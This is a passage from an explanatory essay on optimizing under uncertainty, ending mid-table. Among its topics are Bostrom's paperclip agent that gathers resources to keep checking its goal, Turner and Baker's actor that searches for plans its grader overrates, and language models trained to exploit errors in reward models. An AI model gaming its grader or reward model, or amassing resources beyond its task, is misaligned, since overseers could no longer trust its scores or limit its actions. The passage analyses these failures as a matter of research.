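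Choosing A makes sense for someone who needs 0.5 to survive and has no use for more. It is much harder to defend for an agent that makes the same kind of choice many times, because over a hundred independent choices B brings in about 300, give or take 30, while A brings in about 100.

The example treats the figure of 3 as B's average value given everything the agent knows. If it is only a raw estimate with an error of 3, the optimizer's curse applies. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to blend each estimate with a prior expectation, giving noisy estimates less weight. Suppose options of this sort are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. B's estimate then shrinks from 3 to 0.3 and A's from 1 to 0.94, so A is the better choice. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, the corrected values are 1.5 for B and 0.99 for A, and B is better. For an agent that cares only about average value,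 this correction already accounts for the noise, and a further penalty would count it twice.

A trustworthy prior is hard to find, and other safeguards are weaker than they look. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that large spurious benefits can survive even the combination of an accurate model, randomly assigned data, and separate samples for fitting and evaluation. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates three targets for correction, including an accurate value for the winner and low regret about the choice, and finds that the best method depends on the target.

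Many organizations accept a new policy only if its estimated improvement is statistically significant. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), works out which policy is most likely to pass this test. The test uses a z-score, which is the policy's estimated improvement divided by the standard error of that estimate. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to existing practice and makes a "small but confident improvement". Any further gain in expected value reduces significance.

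Their formulas also apply to two patients who resemble options A and B. An earlier trial assigned a treatment by coin toss. The treatment improves the first patient's outcome by 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the second's by 6, with a standard deviation of 3. Outcomes with and without treatment are equally far from zero, on opposite sides. Treating both patients improves on the coin toss by an average of 2, with an expected z-score of 1.33. The policy most likely to pass has an expected z-score of 4.12, but its average improvement is only 0.53. It always treats the first patient but treats the second, who would benefit three times as much, only 51% of the time. The researchers don't recommend this extreme. They offer the whole range of trade-offs, so that decision-makers can see how much average improvement they would give up for more certainty.

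### Rewards for being certain

So far the agent has made one choice with fixed information, but an agent that acts over time can also change what it knows. Under partial observability, it sees only part of the world and keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.5 that a signal is present. If a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports a signal, that probability rises to 0.8, and a second independent report raises it to 0.94.

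In the standard model, rewards depend on what happens in the world, and information is useful only if it leads to better actions. *Attention When You Need* (Matthew, Boominathan and colleagues, 2025) computes the best policies for an agent that watches for a signal and can give up some reward for more reliable observations. While the agent thinks a signal is unlikely, it waits and gives up nothing. When it is unsure, it gives up some reward to look more carefully. Once it is nearly sure there is a signal, it reports it without looking again, since another look would probably only confirm what it already believes.

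A designer can instead reward certainty directly. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and zero when one outcome is certain. In the example above, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.32 after two reports. An agent rewarded for low entropy has a reason to take a third reading even if no result could change what it does next. It will also prefer places where readings are informative, regardless of what else is there.

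Roy and Thrun (1999), in *Coastal Navigation with Mobile Robots*, built a planner that chooses routes partly by how certain the robot will be of its position on arrival. Sailors without satellite navigation used to stay near the coast because landmarks told them where they were. Minerva, a museum tour guide robot, could locate itself near walls with its laser range finder, but the laser picked up little in the middle of a large hall. Roy and Thrun added the entropy of the robot's position to the quantities the planner tracked, and they reduced the reward for reaching the goal in proportion to the entropy on arrival. A conventional planner sent the robot straight across the hall. The new one sent it towards an obstacle until the laser could detect the obstacle and fix the robot's position, and then on to the goal. The robot arrived with less uncertainty at every laser range they tried, and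 the advantage was greatest at short range.

The detour did no damage, partly because Roy and Thrun's planner penalized travel close to obstacles and gave collisions an infinite penalty. The museum's layout also helped. *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) describes an earlier version that accounted for visitors who blocked the laser. It assumed that visitors were spread evenly through the building, so longer beams were more likely to hit someone and readings were most reliable where many walls were close by. Minerva travelled 44 km in two weeks among about 50,000 people. Its preference for sure readings drew it away from open floor, though a robot that navigated by recognizing faces would have had the opposite preference.

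### The dark room

If certainty is rewarding, an agent might get it most easily by hiding. Critics have raised this objection against the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which says that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the creature's own model assigns to what it senses. A dark, silent room is almost perfectly predictable, so the principle seems to imply that animals should find one and stay there.

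Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012) that surprise depends on the model, and that an animal's model comes from evolution in a world where it moves about and eats. If a creature expects to find food on 90% of days, a day with food carries 0.15 bits of surprise and a day without food carries 3.3. The dark room has no food, so it is very surprising to that creature, which does better to go out and look for some.

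The reply works for animals whose expectations are largely fixed, but it relies on those expectations serving as preferences. If the creature could learn from the room that food comes on only 10% of days, the figures would swap and hunger would stop being surprising. An engineered agent that learns all its expectations from experience lacks this protection unless its designers fix some expectations in advance. Harm to others would not deter it either if it had learned to expect that harm.

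Low surprise is also different from low uncertainty about the world. In the dark room, sensor readings are predictable but carry almost no information about what is outside. A robot designed to reduce uncertainty about its position would leave, because the entropy of its position estimate stays high there. Minerva's planner sent it to places where its sensors had something to detect, which is closer to how the drone was drawn to the colony.

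### An agent that keeps checking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that even a modest goal can produce unlimited effort if the agent maximizes the probability that it has met the goal. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After it has made them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that its memory is reliable. Counting again would make it slightly surer, as would making spare paperclips or getting more computing power to think about how it might be mistaken. Since it values nothing else, it keeps going and gathers whatever resources help.

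The first premise, that the agent never becomes certain, holds for an ideal reasoner with fallible evidence. Each independent report from the 80% sensor multiplies the odds by four, but certainty would require infinite odds, which no finite number of reports can produce. Real software may reach certainty through rounding. A program that stores the probability of success in the usual 64-bit format rounds values close enough to 1 up to 1. If the probability of failure started at 1% and fell tenfold with each check, the stored value would be exactly 1 after fifteen checks. But this would be an artifact of the format, and a program that stored the probability of failure instead could run hundreds more checks before that value rounded to zero.

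Another premise is that further effort always helps. Recounting with the same faulty counter may not help, because the errors repeat. An agent with no other options would then stop, but Bostrom's agent is capable enough to build a different counter.

The argument also assumes that the agent maximizes the probability, but a designer could instead have it stop at 95%. Bostrom replies that this rule would permit a modest plan but not require one, because a plan that pushes the probability as high as possible also meets the 95% threshold, and the agent might settle on that plan first. His reply shows that the rule doesn't guarantee a modest plan, but it gives little reason to expect the extreme one, especially from an agent that tries low-effort plans first.

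The most important premise is that checking carries no penalty for the agent. Suppose success is worth 1, there is a 1% chance of an undetected fault, and each check finds and repairs nine in ten of the faults that remain. The first check adds 0.009 to the probability of success, the second adds 0.0009, and each later check adds a tenth as much as the one before. If each check lowers the agent's utility by one millionth of the value of success, the agent stops after four, because a fifth would add less than that. Matthew and colleagues' agent stops looking for the same reason.

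A penalty therefore stops the agent from trying to become surer only if it covers every way of doing so. After four checks, the chance of failure is one in a million, so reducing it further can gain the agent at most a millionth. If the objective penalizes only checks, that small gain is enough to justify guarding the paperclips with an army, because the army carries no penalty.

Suppose also that each check does 0.001 of harm to someone else. Only the first check is then worth making. The agent still makes four, because its stopping rule correctly follows an objective that omits this harm. The last three checks together do 0.003 of harm and raise the chance of success by less than 0.001.

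### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied the same omission in pay. In a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employer who sees only imperfect measures of what a worker does. The worker dislikes risk, so noisy measures make performance pay expensive, since the employer has to compensate the worker for gambling on the noise. In the simplest version, where effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, the best rate of pay for a task is

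worth of the task / (1 + r·k·σ²),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, k is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

Suppose r·k is 1, two tasks are equally valuable, and their measurement errors have the same standard deviations as options A and B, 0.25 and 3. The employer should then pay 94% of the first task's worth and 10% of the second's, so the worker puts over nine times as much effort into the task that is easier to measure. Neither of them has made a mistake or forgotten anything. The employer pays less for the second task because paying by a noisy measure costs too much.

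When tasks compete for the same hours, performance pay for one draws effort away from the others. In Holmström and Milgrom's best-known example, bonuses for test scores may lead teachers to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which tests barely measure. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract can be a fixed salary with no bonus, even when test scores are perfectly accurate. This solution relies on teachers doing a fair amount of both kinds of work without a bonus, which a system that acts only to raise its score would not do.

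Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which optimization drives every attribute left out of the reward to its minimum, describes such a system. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. The total value is the sum of the four attributes, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100.

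Suppose the attributes start at 2, 4, 6 and 6. The system maximizes its own score by raising the first two to 7.07 each and letting the others fall to zero. Its score rises from 6 to 14.1, but the total value of all four falls from 18 to 14.1. The highest possible total is 20, with all four at 5.

A minimum is not always a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask when optimization must eventually push total value below any given level. They give two conditions. The first is that going far enough in any direction leads to states that either require more resources than are available or are worse than any chosen standard, a property called compactness. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Under some technical assumptions, they show that compactness holds when the benefit of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as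 the attribute grows.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* argues that compactness is too weak because the theorem concerns what would happen if attributes could fall far enough, and they may not be able to. In one example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, only happiness is measured, and neither can go below zero. Maximizing happiness always ends with a total value of about 4.25, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each but a gain if it started with 2 of each. The paper argues that compactness is also too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a worst possible level, even though optimizing a proxy can do damage on such a scale.

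Neth proposes replacing it with a condition called Actual Balance. Actual Balance requires that some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. When the condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. The recommendation system meets the condition, because with diversity at zero the other three attributes can total at most 17.3, less than the initial 18.

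This version is more useful because someone could try to check it in a real case by judging the present state and one neglected attribute, rather than how bad things could get without limit. But like the original theorem, it describes where optimization ends, not how soon the damage starts. Neth also points out that the model doesn't include uncertainty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the robot could hold the unmentioned attributes constant, or that people could keep revising its objective as different attributes become important. Neth objects that both solutions require measuring the attributes, or at least their effects, and that people used a proxy because the attributes were hard to measure.

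### Agents that optimize a grader

In these models of omitted attributes, the system's score is an accurate count of what it measures. *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* (Turner and Baker, 2022) instead considers a system whose score can be wrong. An actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, for instance by how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor's only aim is a high rating, it has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates.

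Turner and Baker illustrate this with two imaginary children. One wants to work hard and behave well. The other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. They act alike at first. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the gym. Eventually he finds a string of meaningless scribbles that would make her rating jump from the usual 8 or 9 to 10 million.

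This confidence is mistaken, unlike the drone's correct 0.95 at the colony. It isn't sensor tampering either, because the grader can be a hypothetical judge that the actor never touches. Turner's *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022) adds that the argument is about what a trained agent is trying to do. Developers can use grades during training without producing an agent that cares about them.

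Turner and Baker call the problem an extreme case of the optimizer's curse, since the actor picks the top-rated plan out of an enormous number. But a large number of plans isn't enough to produce extreme errors. If the grader's errors follow a bell curve, the highest error among a million plans averages only about 4.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 among ten. The argument depends on some plans, like the scribbles, having errors vastly larger than a bell curve would allow. Turner and Baker think such plans exist for any grader people could build, and that Smith and Winkler's correction would fail too, because a wide enough search would find the flaws in the prior. Turner judges from thought experiments, with about 95% confidence, that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence.

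They advise avoiding agents that search all possible plans for the highest rating. They note that a person choosing among three research projects also overrates the winner, but seldom disastrously. A narrower search reduces the risk, but an agent that picks the best-rated of a few thousand plans still selects for errors in the ratings, and searching widely is part of what makes a planner useful.

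## Experiments and records of people searching where data exist

O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, traced the drunkard's story back to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. A policeman finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight, looking for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. The man explains that he is searching in the square because the light is better there.

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. People usually attribute it to psychological bias, and Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, lists it among the biases that scientists are prone to. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, a working paper revised in 2025, argue that rational people will do the same if each can wait for someone else to search where data are lacking.

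### Why a decent option can stop a search

In their model, several players choose among projects of unknown value over two periods. Each project is worth L, M or H (low, medium or high), and everyone knows how common each value is. In the first period the players choose in turn, seeing which projects the others picked but not what those projects are worth. The values of the chosen projects then become public, and everyone chooses again. Each player earns the total value of their two choices, and players who choose the same project each earn its full value.

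If the players know nothing about the projects at the start, every project looks equally good, so they lose nothing by spreading out. When there are at least as many players as projects, together they try every project in the first period and all move to the best one in the second.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth M. A player who tries an unknown project gives up M in the first period and gets the average value of an unknown project instead. In return, the player has a chance p_H of finding a project worth H, and so of earning H − M more in the second period. Staying with the known project is better for the player if

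M − (p_L·L + p_M·M + p_H·H) > p_H·(H − M).

In the paper's example, five players choose among five projects, each worth 0, 6 or 15 with probabilities 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The players know that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so trying one means giving up an expected 2.4 in the first period for an expected gain of only 1.8 in the second. All five players therefore choose the known project in both periods and earn 12 each. If they had known nothing about any project, they would have earned 14.6 each on average, and their chance of finding a project worth 15 would have been 67% instead of zero.

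The 1.8 is only the explorer's own gain. If the new project is worth 15, the other four players will switch to it, so each of them also gains 1.8 on average. One player's exploration is therefore worth 9 to the group and costs 2.4, but the explorer pays the whole cost and gets a fifth of the benefit. Each player would rather let someone else explore, which economists call free-riding. Knowing about the medium project isn't harmful by itself, because the five would average 15.4 if one player took that project and the other four each tried a different unknown one.

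Like Koopman's searcher, each player makes the best choice for his own goal, but the group ends up poorer than it needed to be.

The trap occurs only with a certain mix of values. If the chance of a medium project in the example stays at 0.1, the chance of a high-value one must be at least about 0.14 and no more than 0.225. Above that range, exploring is better for the individual, so the players leave the known project. Below it, high-value projects are so rare that taking the 6 twice is better than starting with no information.

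### Gems behind mountains

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in December 2024 with participants from the Vienna Center for Experimental Economics, who played online in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11. An unknown mountain was worth 4 on average, so a player who left a known ruby gave up an average of 2 for an expected gain of 1. Some groups started with no information, while others saw what one mountain hid.

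The main experiment had 120 players and 480 rounds. The third column of the table covers only rounds in which at least one mountain hid a diamond.

| What the group knew at the start | Unknown mountains explored | Rounds in which someone found a diamond | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 73% |
| One topaz | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| One ruby | 45% | 46% | 68% |
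| One diamond | 3% | 100% | 99% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and payoffs, the researchers estimate that revealing a ruby cut group earnings by about 5% and the chance of finding a diamond by 56%. Groups that knew of a ruby earned 4.8 units of the game's money more than uninformed groups in the first period and 8.0 less in the second. This matches the model's prediction, since the ruby is a good first choice but leaves the group with nothing better to move to.

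The model predicts that nobody leaves a known ruby, but these groups still explored nearly half of the unknown mountains. It also assumes that players care only about average earnings, but the more risk-averse ones were more likely to stay with the ruby. Caution and free-riding both keep a player there, so the experiment can't fully separate them. One way to separate them would be to pay every player the group's average earnings, which the experiment didn't do. A free-rider would then have a reason to explore, while a very cautious player might still stay.

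In some extra rounds, which tested the effect of competition, only the first three players to choose a mountain in each period earned anything from it. Revealing a ruby still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points. The chance of finding a diamond also fell by about 24 points, though the evidence for that drop is weak. When only the first player to choose a mountain earned anything, revealing a ruby changed neither exploration nor the chance of finding a diamond.

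Competition weakens the effect by taking away the safe option, not by making players more generous or adventurous. Once three players have claimed the ruby, the other two can earn something only by going elsewhere. In the earlier example, the chance that someone finds a project worth 15 is zero when all five players can share the known project, 36% when only three can, and 59% when only one can.

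### Genes and diseases

Researchers looking for the genetic cause of a disease must similarly choose between following up a gene that earlier papers have linked to the disease and trying one of the other 19,000 or so protein-coding genes.

Hoelzemann and colleagues compare two rare disorders. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes extremely low levels of HDL cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Research concentrated on that gene, and nobody discovered until 1999 that mutations in a different gene, ABCA1, cause the disease. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, produced only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991, although the two diseases had a similar number of publications.

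The researchers tested whether this is a general pattern using DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence for each link between a gene and a disease. They counted links in the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs, the next 30% as medium and the rest as low. They then compared diseases whose best link before 2000 was medium with diseases whose links before then were all low.

The paper's introduction reports that, in a sample of 3,864 diseases, a medium early lead made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years on average. The main results, for 4,760 diseases, are smaller, at 10.5 points and 1.7 years. The larger figures match a stricter comparison limited to diseases with more than 25 publications. When the researchers included every disease with more than five publications, the drop was 4.3 points, which could be due to chance. The direction of the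 effect is fairly consistent across their checks, but its size depends a good deal on which diseases they count and where they draw the line between medium and high.

The delay partly repeats the finding that fewer breakthroughs occurred, because the published averages are consistent only if a disease with no breakthrough by 2019 counts as a 39-year wait. Among diseases that did have a breakthrough, a medium early lead was associated with a delay of about 0.7 years, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

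A more direct sign of the mechanism is that researchers tried fewer new genes after finding a medium gene. The number per paper fell by 24% relative to the average, with no decline beforehand. The same thing happened among diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where researchers had more reason to believe a better gene existed.

Still, early leads aren't distributed randomly across diseases, and the diseases that yield medium genes first may be harder to solve. Hoelzemann and colleagues tried to get around this problem by using the fact that many human genes have a close counterpart in mice. Researchers tend to study those genes first because mouse experiments are cheaper. For some diseases, many of these genes happen to be medium, so researchers are likely to come across a medium one early. Of the 27 candidate genes for Tangier disease with mouse counterparts, 7 are medium,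 compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

The researchers used this share as an instrumental variable, meaning one that shifts the suspected cause and should affect the outcome only through that cause. With this method, they estimated that a medium early lead lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by 15.9 years. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because the comparison group now includes diseases that had their breakthrough before 2000.

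The method also assumes that the share of medium genes affects breakthroughs only by steering early research. But if more of a disease's convenient genes are medium, fewer may be high, and the disease would then have fewer breakthroughs even if everyone searched perfectly. The mouse evidence makes it less likely that some unrelated feature of the diseases explains the whole pattern, but it doesn't settle how large the effect is.

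Competition also seems to matter. A medium early lead was associated with a 16.5-percentage-point drop in the chance of a breakthrough among diseases with the fewest lead scientists, compared with a statistically insignificant 4.4-point drop among those with the most. But the second estimate is so imprecise that the true drop could be just as large as the first.

Researchers may also keep studying familiar genes because they have the tools to do so. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011) counts citations for the 518 human kinases, a family of enzymes that includes many drug targets. By 2002, the 50 most popular kinases had received 84% of all citations. In 2009, years after the whole family had become known, the same 50 still received 74%, while the 300 least popular received 5%.

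The same researchers looked at 48 proteins called nuclear receptors. About 30 were discovered at roughly the same time in the mid-1990s, and drug companies tried to make chemical tools for studying all of them but succeeded only for some. By 2009, each of the 19 most cited receptors had a high-quality tool that anyone could buy, compared with 2 of the other 29. Isserlin and colleagues admit that they can't fully separate cause from correlation, though citations tended to rise after a tool came out.

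A shortage of tools would need a different remedy than free-riding would. A scientist who would have to spend years making tools before studying a protein may avoid it even if nobody else is working on the disease. Isserlin and colleagues also blame grant reviewers, who want preliminary results and a good chance of success, both easier to offer for a well-studied protein.

### When people choose the unknown

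If people were simply biased towards searching where they already have data, they would prefer familiar options even with no money at stake and nobody to free-ride on. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. In it, 194 people played up to 22 rounds of a card game with four tables, each with two decks. On every turn, a player chose one of two available tables and turned over a card from one of its decks. The aim was to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour. Players earned nothing while exploring, but got $0.25 for each correct answer in a test at the end.

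Participants mostly chose the table they knew less about. But on the about 22% of turns when they knew very little about either table, they preferred the one they knew slightly better, even though this slowed their learning.

The researchers think this saves mental effort, because it is hard to keep track of several things one barely knows. Their evidence is indirect. They couldn't compare decision times directly, since choices between two unfamiliar tables are harder anyway, so they relied partly on a related habit of returning to the last table, which was associated with quicker decisions. The best learners also retreated to the familiar table most often. But among people equally drawn to uncertainty the rest of the time, those who retreated more did worse on the test.

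The article also cites earlier experiments in which every choice earned a reward. People often passed over uncertain options in favour of ones they knew to be good, much as the players in Vienna stayed with a ruby. They also explored less when they were short of time or had other things to think about. Together, the experiments suggest that people will try uncertain options quite readily if staying with what they know earns them nothing. This fits Hoelzemann and colleagues' emphasis on incentives, though the retreat to familiar tables shows that incentives don't fully explain how people search.

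### Two searches without a clear streetlight

PubPeer is a website where anyone can comment on published scientific papers, often to point out flaws such as duplicated images. Commenters need to read a paper first, so they might comment more on papers that are free to read. In *Streetlight Effect in Post-Publication Peer Review*, Maddi, Monneau and colleagues (2023) examined 51,882 papers with comments, after removing 47,633 that only an automated checker had commented on.

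When Maddi and colleagues compared papers within the same field, they found no streetlight effect on PubPeer, where open-access papers were 16% less common than expected. Open-access journals were 33% more common on PubPeer than in scientific publishing as a whole, but PubPeer's users mostly discuss biology and medicine, where open access is more common.

The study concludes that scrutiny doesn't depend on access, which is slightly too strong. It suggests that commenters may get paywalled papers from pirate libraries, in which case those papers weren't really inaccessible. It also suggests that open-access papers may have fewer flaws. If so, commenters could be checking open papers more often and still finding less to criticize. The study does show how easily a difference between fields can be mistaken for a streetlight effect.

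After someone found a rare bird at a roadside rest stop near Patagonia, Arizona, other birdwatchers went to see it and found another. North American birdwatchers now call it the Patagonia picnic table effect when a rare bird draws people to a site and they find more rare birds there.

Laney, Hallman and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of rare birds on observer effort and subsequent rarity discovery*, tested this with eBird, a database where birdwatchers submit checklists of the species they see on each outing. They found 273 occasions between 2008 and 2017 when someone reported a very rare bird in the United States, and compared each with quieter periods before and after at the same place. The number of checklists per day rose as birdwatchers came to see the rare bird, but the number of further rarities did not rise significantly, either per day or per 1,000 checklists.

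Those two results seem inconsistent, because if each checklist at a site is as likely as before to include a new rarity, more checklists should mean more rarities per day. The study is good evidence against a large picnic table effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one because rarities appeared on only about 8 in every 1,000 checklists.

Comparing each site with itself at other times also matters, because over half of the discoveries were in southern Arizona, Texas or Florida, where rare birds turn up more often anyway. Anyone who compared those places with the rest of the country would have found more rarities there and might have wrongly credited the crowds. Data on tax audits and police patrols could show whether inspectors' records mislead in a similar way.

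Birdwatching is also the only one of these searches in which the searchers might harm what they are looking for, such as by scaring a bird off its nest, but Laney and colleagues counted checklists and species and did not measure disturbance. The losses in the other studies are diamonds and genes that nobody found. Attention from researchers did not harm the gene APOA1, whereas the protected birds in the drone's colony died from the attention they received. These studies can therefore support only half of the case against confidence-seeking optimizers, because they show that searchers sometimes concentrate on what they already know, but not that this harms anyone or anything there.

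### A dispute about alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One of them, John Wentworth, claims in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field is looking under the streetlight, working on problems because they are easy rather than because solving them is likely to be necessary for human survival. The post starts from this claim and links to other essays for the argument, so it is an opinion about causes and offers no measurements.

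His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, realizes after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Bob's results are easy to see, even though it is hard to tell whether they matter. After enough rounds of this, most people left in the field are working on easy problems. Unlike Hoelzemann and colleagues' model, this explanation doesn't require anyone to free-ride.

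Wentworth also thinks individuals flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors but sees no way to begin. She goes back to an easier problem, then finds a reason why it is useful. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability of a physics PhD, who he thinks can find a way into the hard problems, and letting them form a largely separate community.

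Reviewers on the forum LessWrong later disagreed about the post. One found the accounts of streetlighting and flinching insightful, but thought that researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the central problem. Another objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization of solvable problems. The second reviewer also said that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of people in a major training programme, and that in many fields most work is poor but a few people still do good work.

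Of the objections, search theory most directly supports the one about solvable problems, since the best plan can begin in an easy place. Wentworth allows that, under his selection story, the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. He and his critics disagree about how likely the easy problems are to contain what the field needs, and neither the post nor the reviews include an estimate.

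## Training language models against uncertain reward models

People can judge only a tiny share of the answers a language model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge the rest. Its scores are least reliable for answers unlike the ones people judged, and training a language model for high scores tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Some developers therefore subtract points when a score is uncertain. This removes much of the benefit of exploiting the reward model's mistakes, but it also lowers the scores of good answers that are unlike most of the reward model's training data.

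### From comparisons to a policy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, set out the usual procedure. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the second is

1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂)).

A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the predictions. The choices are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%.

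The developer then uses the scores to improve the language model's policy, which is the rule by which it chooses answers. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead alters the model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and training then maximizes

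average score − β · KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. To calculate it, divide the new probability of an answer by its old probability, take the logarithm, and average the result over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

The policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives a familiar one 90% of the time and an unusual one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 5 and 7, respectively. Training raises the unusual answer's share to 86% with β at 0.5, 45% with β at 1, and only 23% with β at 2. A larger β, which means a stronger drift penalty, favors the familiar answer whether or not the unusual answer's score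 is accurate.

### How training finds overrated answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when the scores are wrong. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with its "gold" scores and used most of these to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

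The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows

d · (a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. This peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d · (a − b·ln d), which falls more slowly after its peak.

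Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The drift penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall occurs with methods that use no reward model and train a policy directly on the comparisons.

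If the reward model's errors are only normally distributed noise, regressional Goodhart alone would not make the gold score fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) offers a geometric explanation for the fall. To illustrate, suppose an answer has detail x and accuracy y, and limited space keeps x + y at or below 1. The reward model scores the answer at 2x + y, but people value it at x + 2y.

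Starting from an empty answer, the fastest way to raise the score is to add two parts detail for each part accuracy, which also improves the answer. Space runs out when detail (x) is 2/3 and accuracy (y) is 1/3, where the score is 1.67 and the true value is 1.33. After that, the score can rise only if detail replaces accuracy. When the answer is all detail, the score has reached 2 and the true value has fallen to 1. Karwowski and colleagues tested many combinations of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

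One overrated answer can distort training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a brief, practical tip. One answer provides it and scores 8. Another is long and repetitive, full of bold text and buzzwords, and scores 20. GRPO, a popular training method, compares each answer's score with the group average, which is 9 here, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The good answer gets −0.15, so training makes it less likely, while the padded one gets +1.66.

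### Estimating and penalizing uncertainty

An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, with no indication of how uncertain it is. The most common way to estimate this uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same data with different random seeds. Their scores should agree on answers like those in the data and vary more on others. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and size, and found that those of the same size were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models had different pretraining seeds, they ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time.

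Ensembles of large models take a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, in which the members share most of one network and differ only in their final layers or in small added modules. A Bayesian last layer uses a single network but treats its final weights as uncertain, so each score is a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. A distributional head predicts a range of possible scores, which is wider when the score is less certain. For example, it can predict the levels that the true score should fall below 10%, 50% and 90% of the time.

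The simplest way to use any of these estimates is to replace the score with

mean − λ × standard deviation,

where λ sets the size of the uncertainty penalty. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, or simply use the lowest score in the ensemble. Suppose five reward models give the familiar answer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the unusual one 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

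| Rule | Familiar answer | Unusual answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 7 | Unusual |
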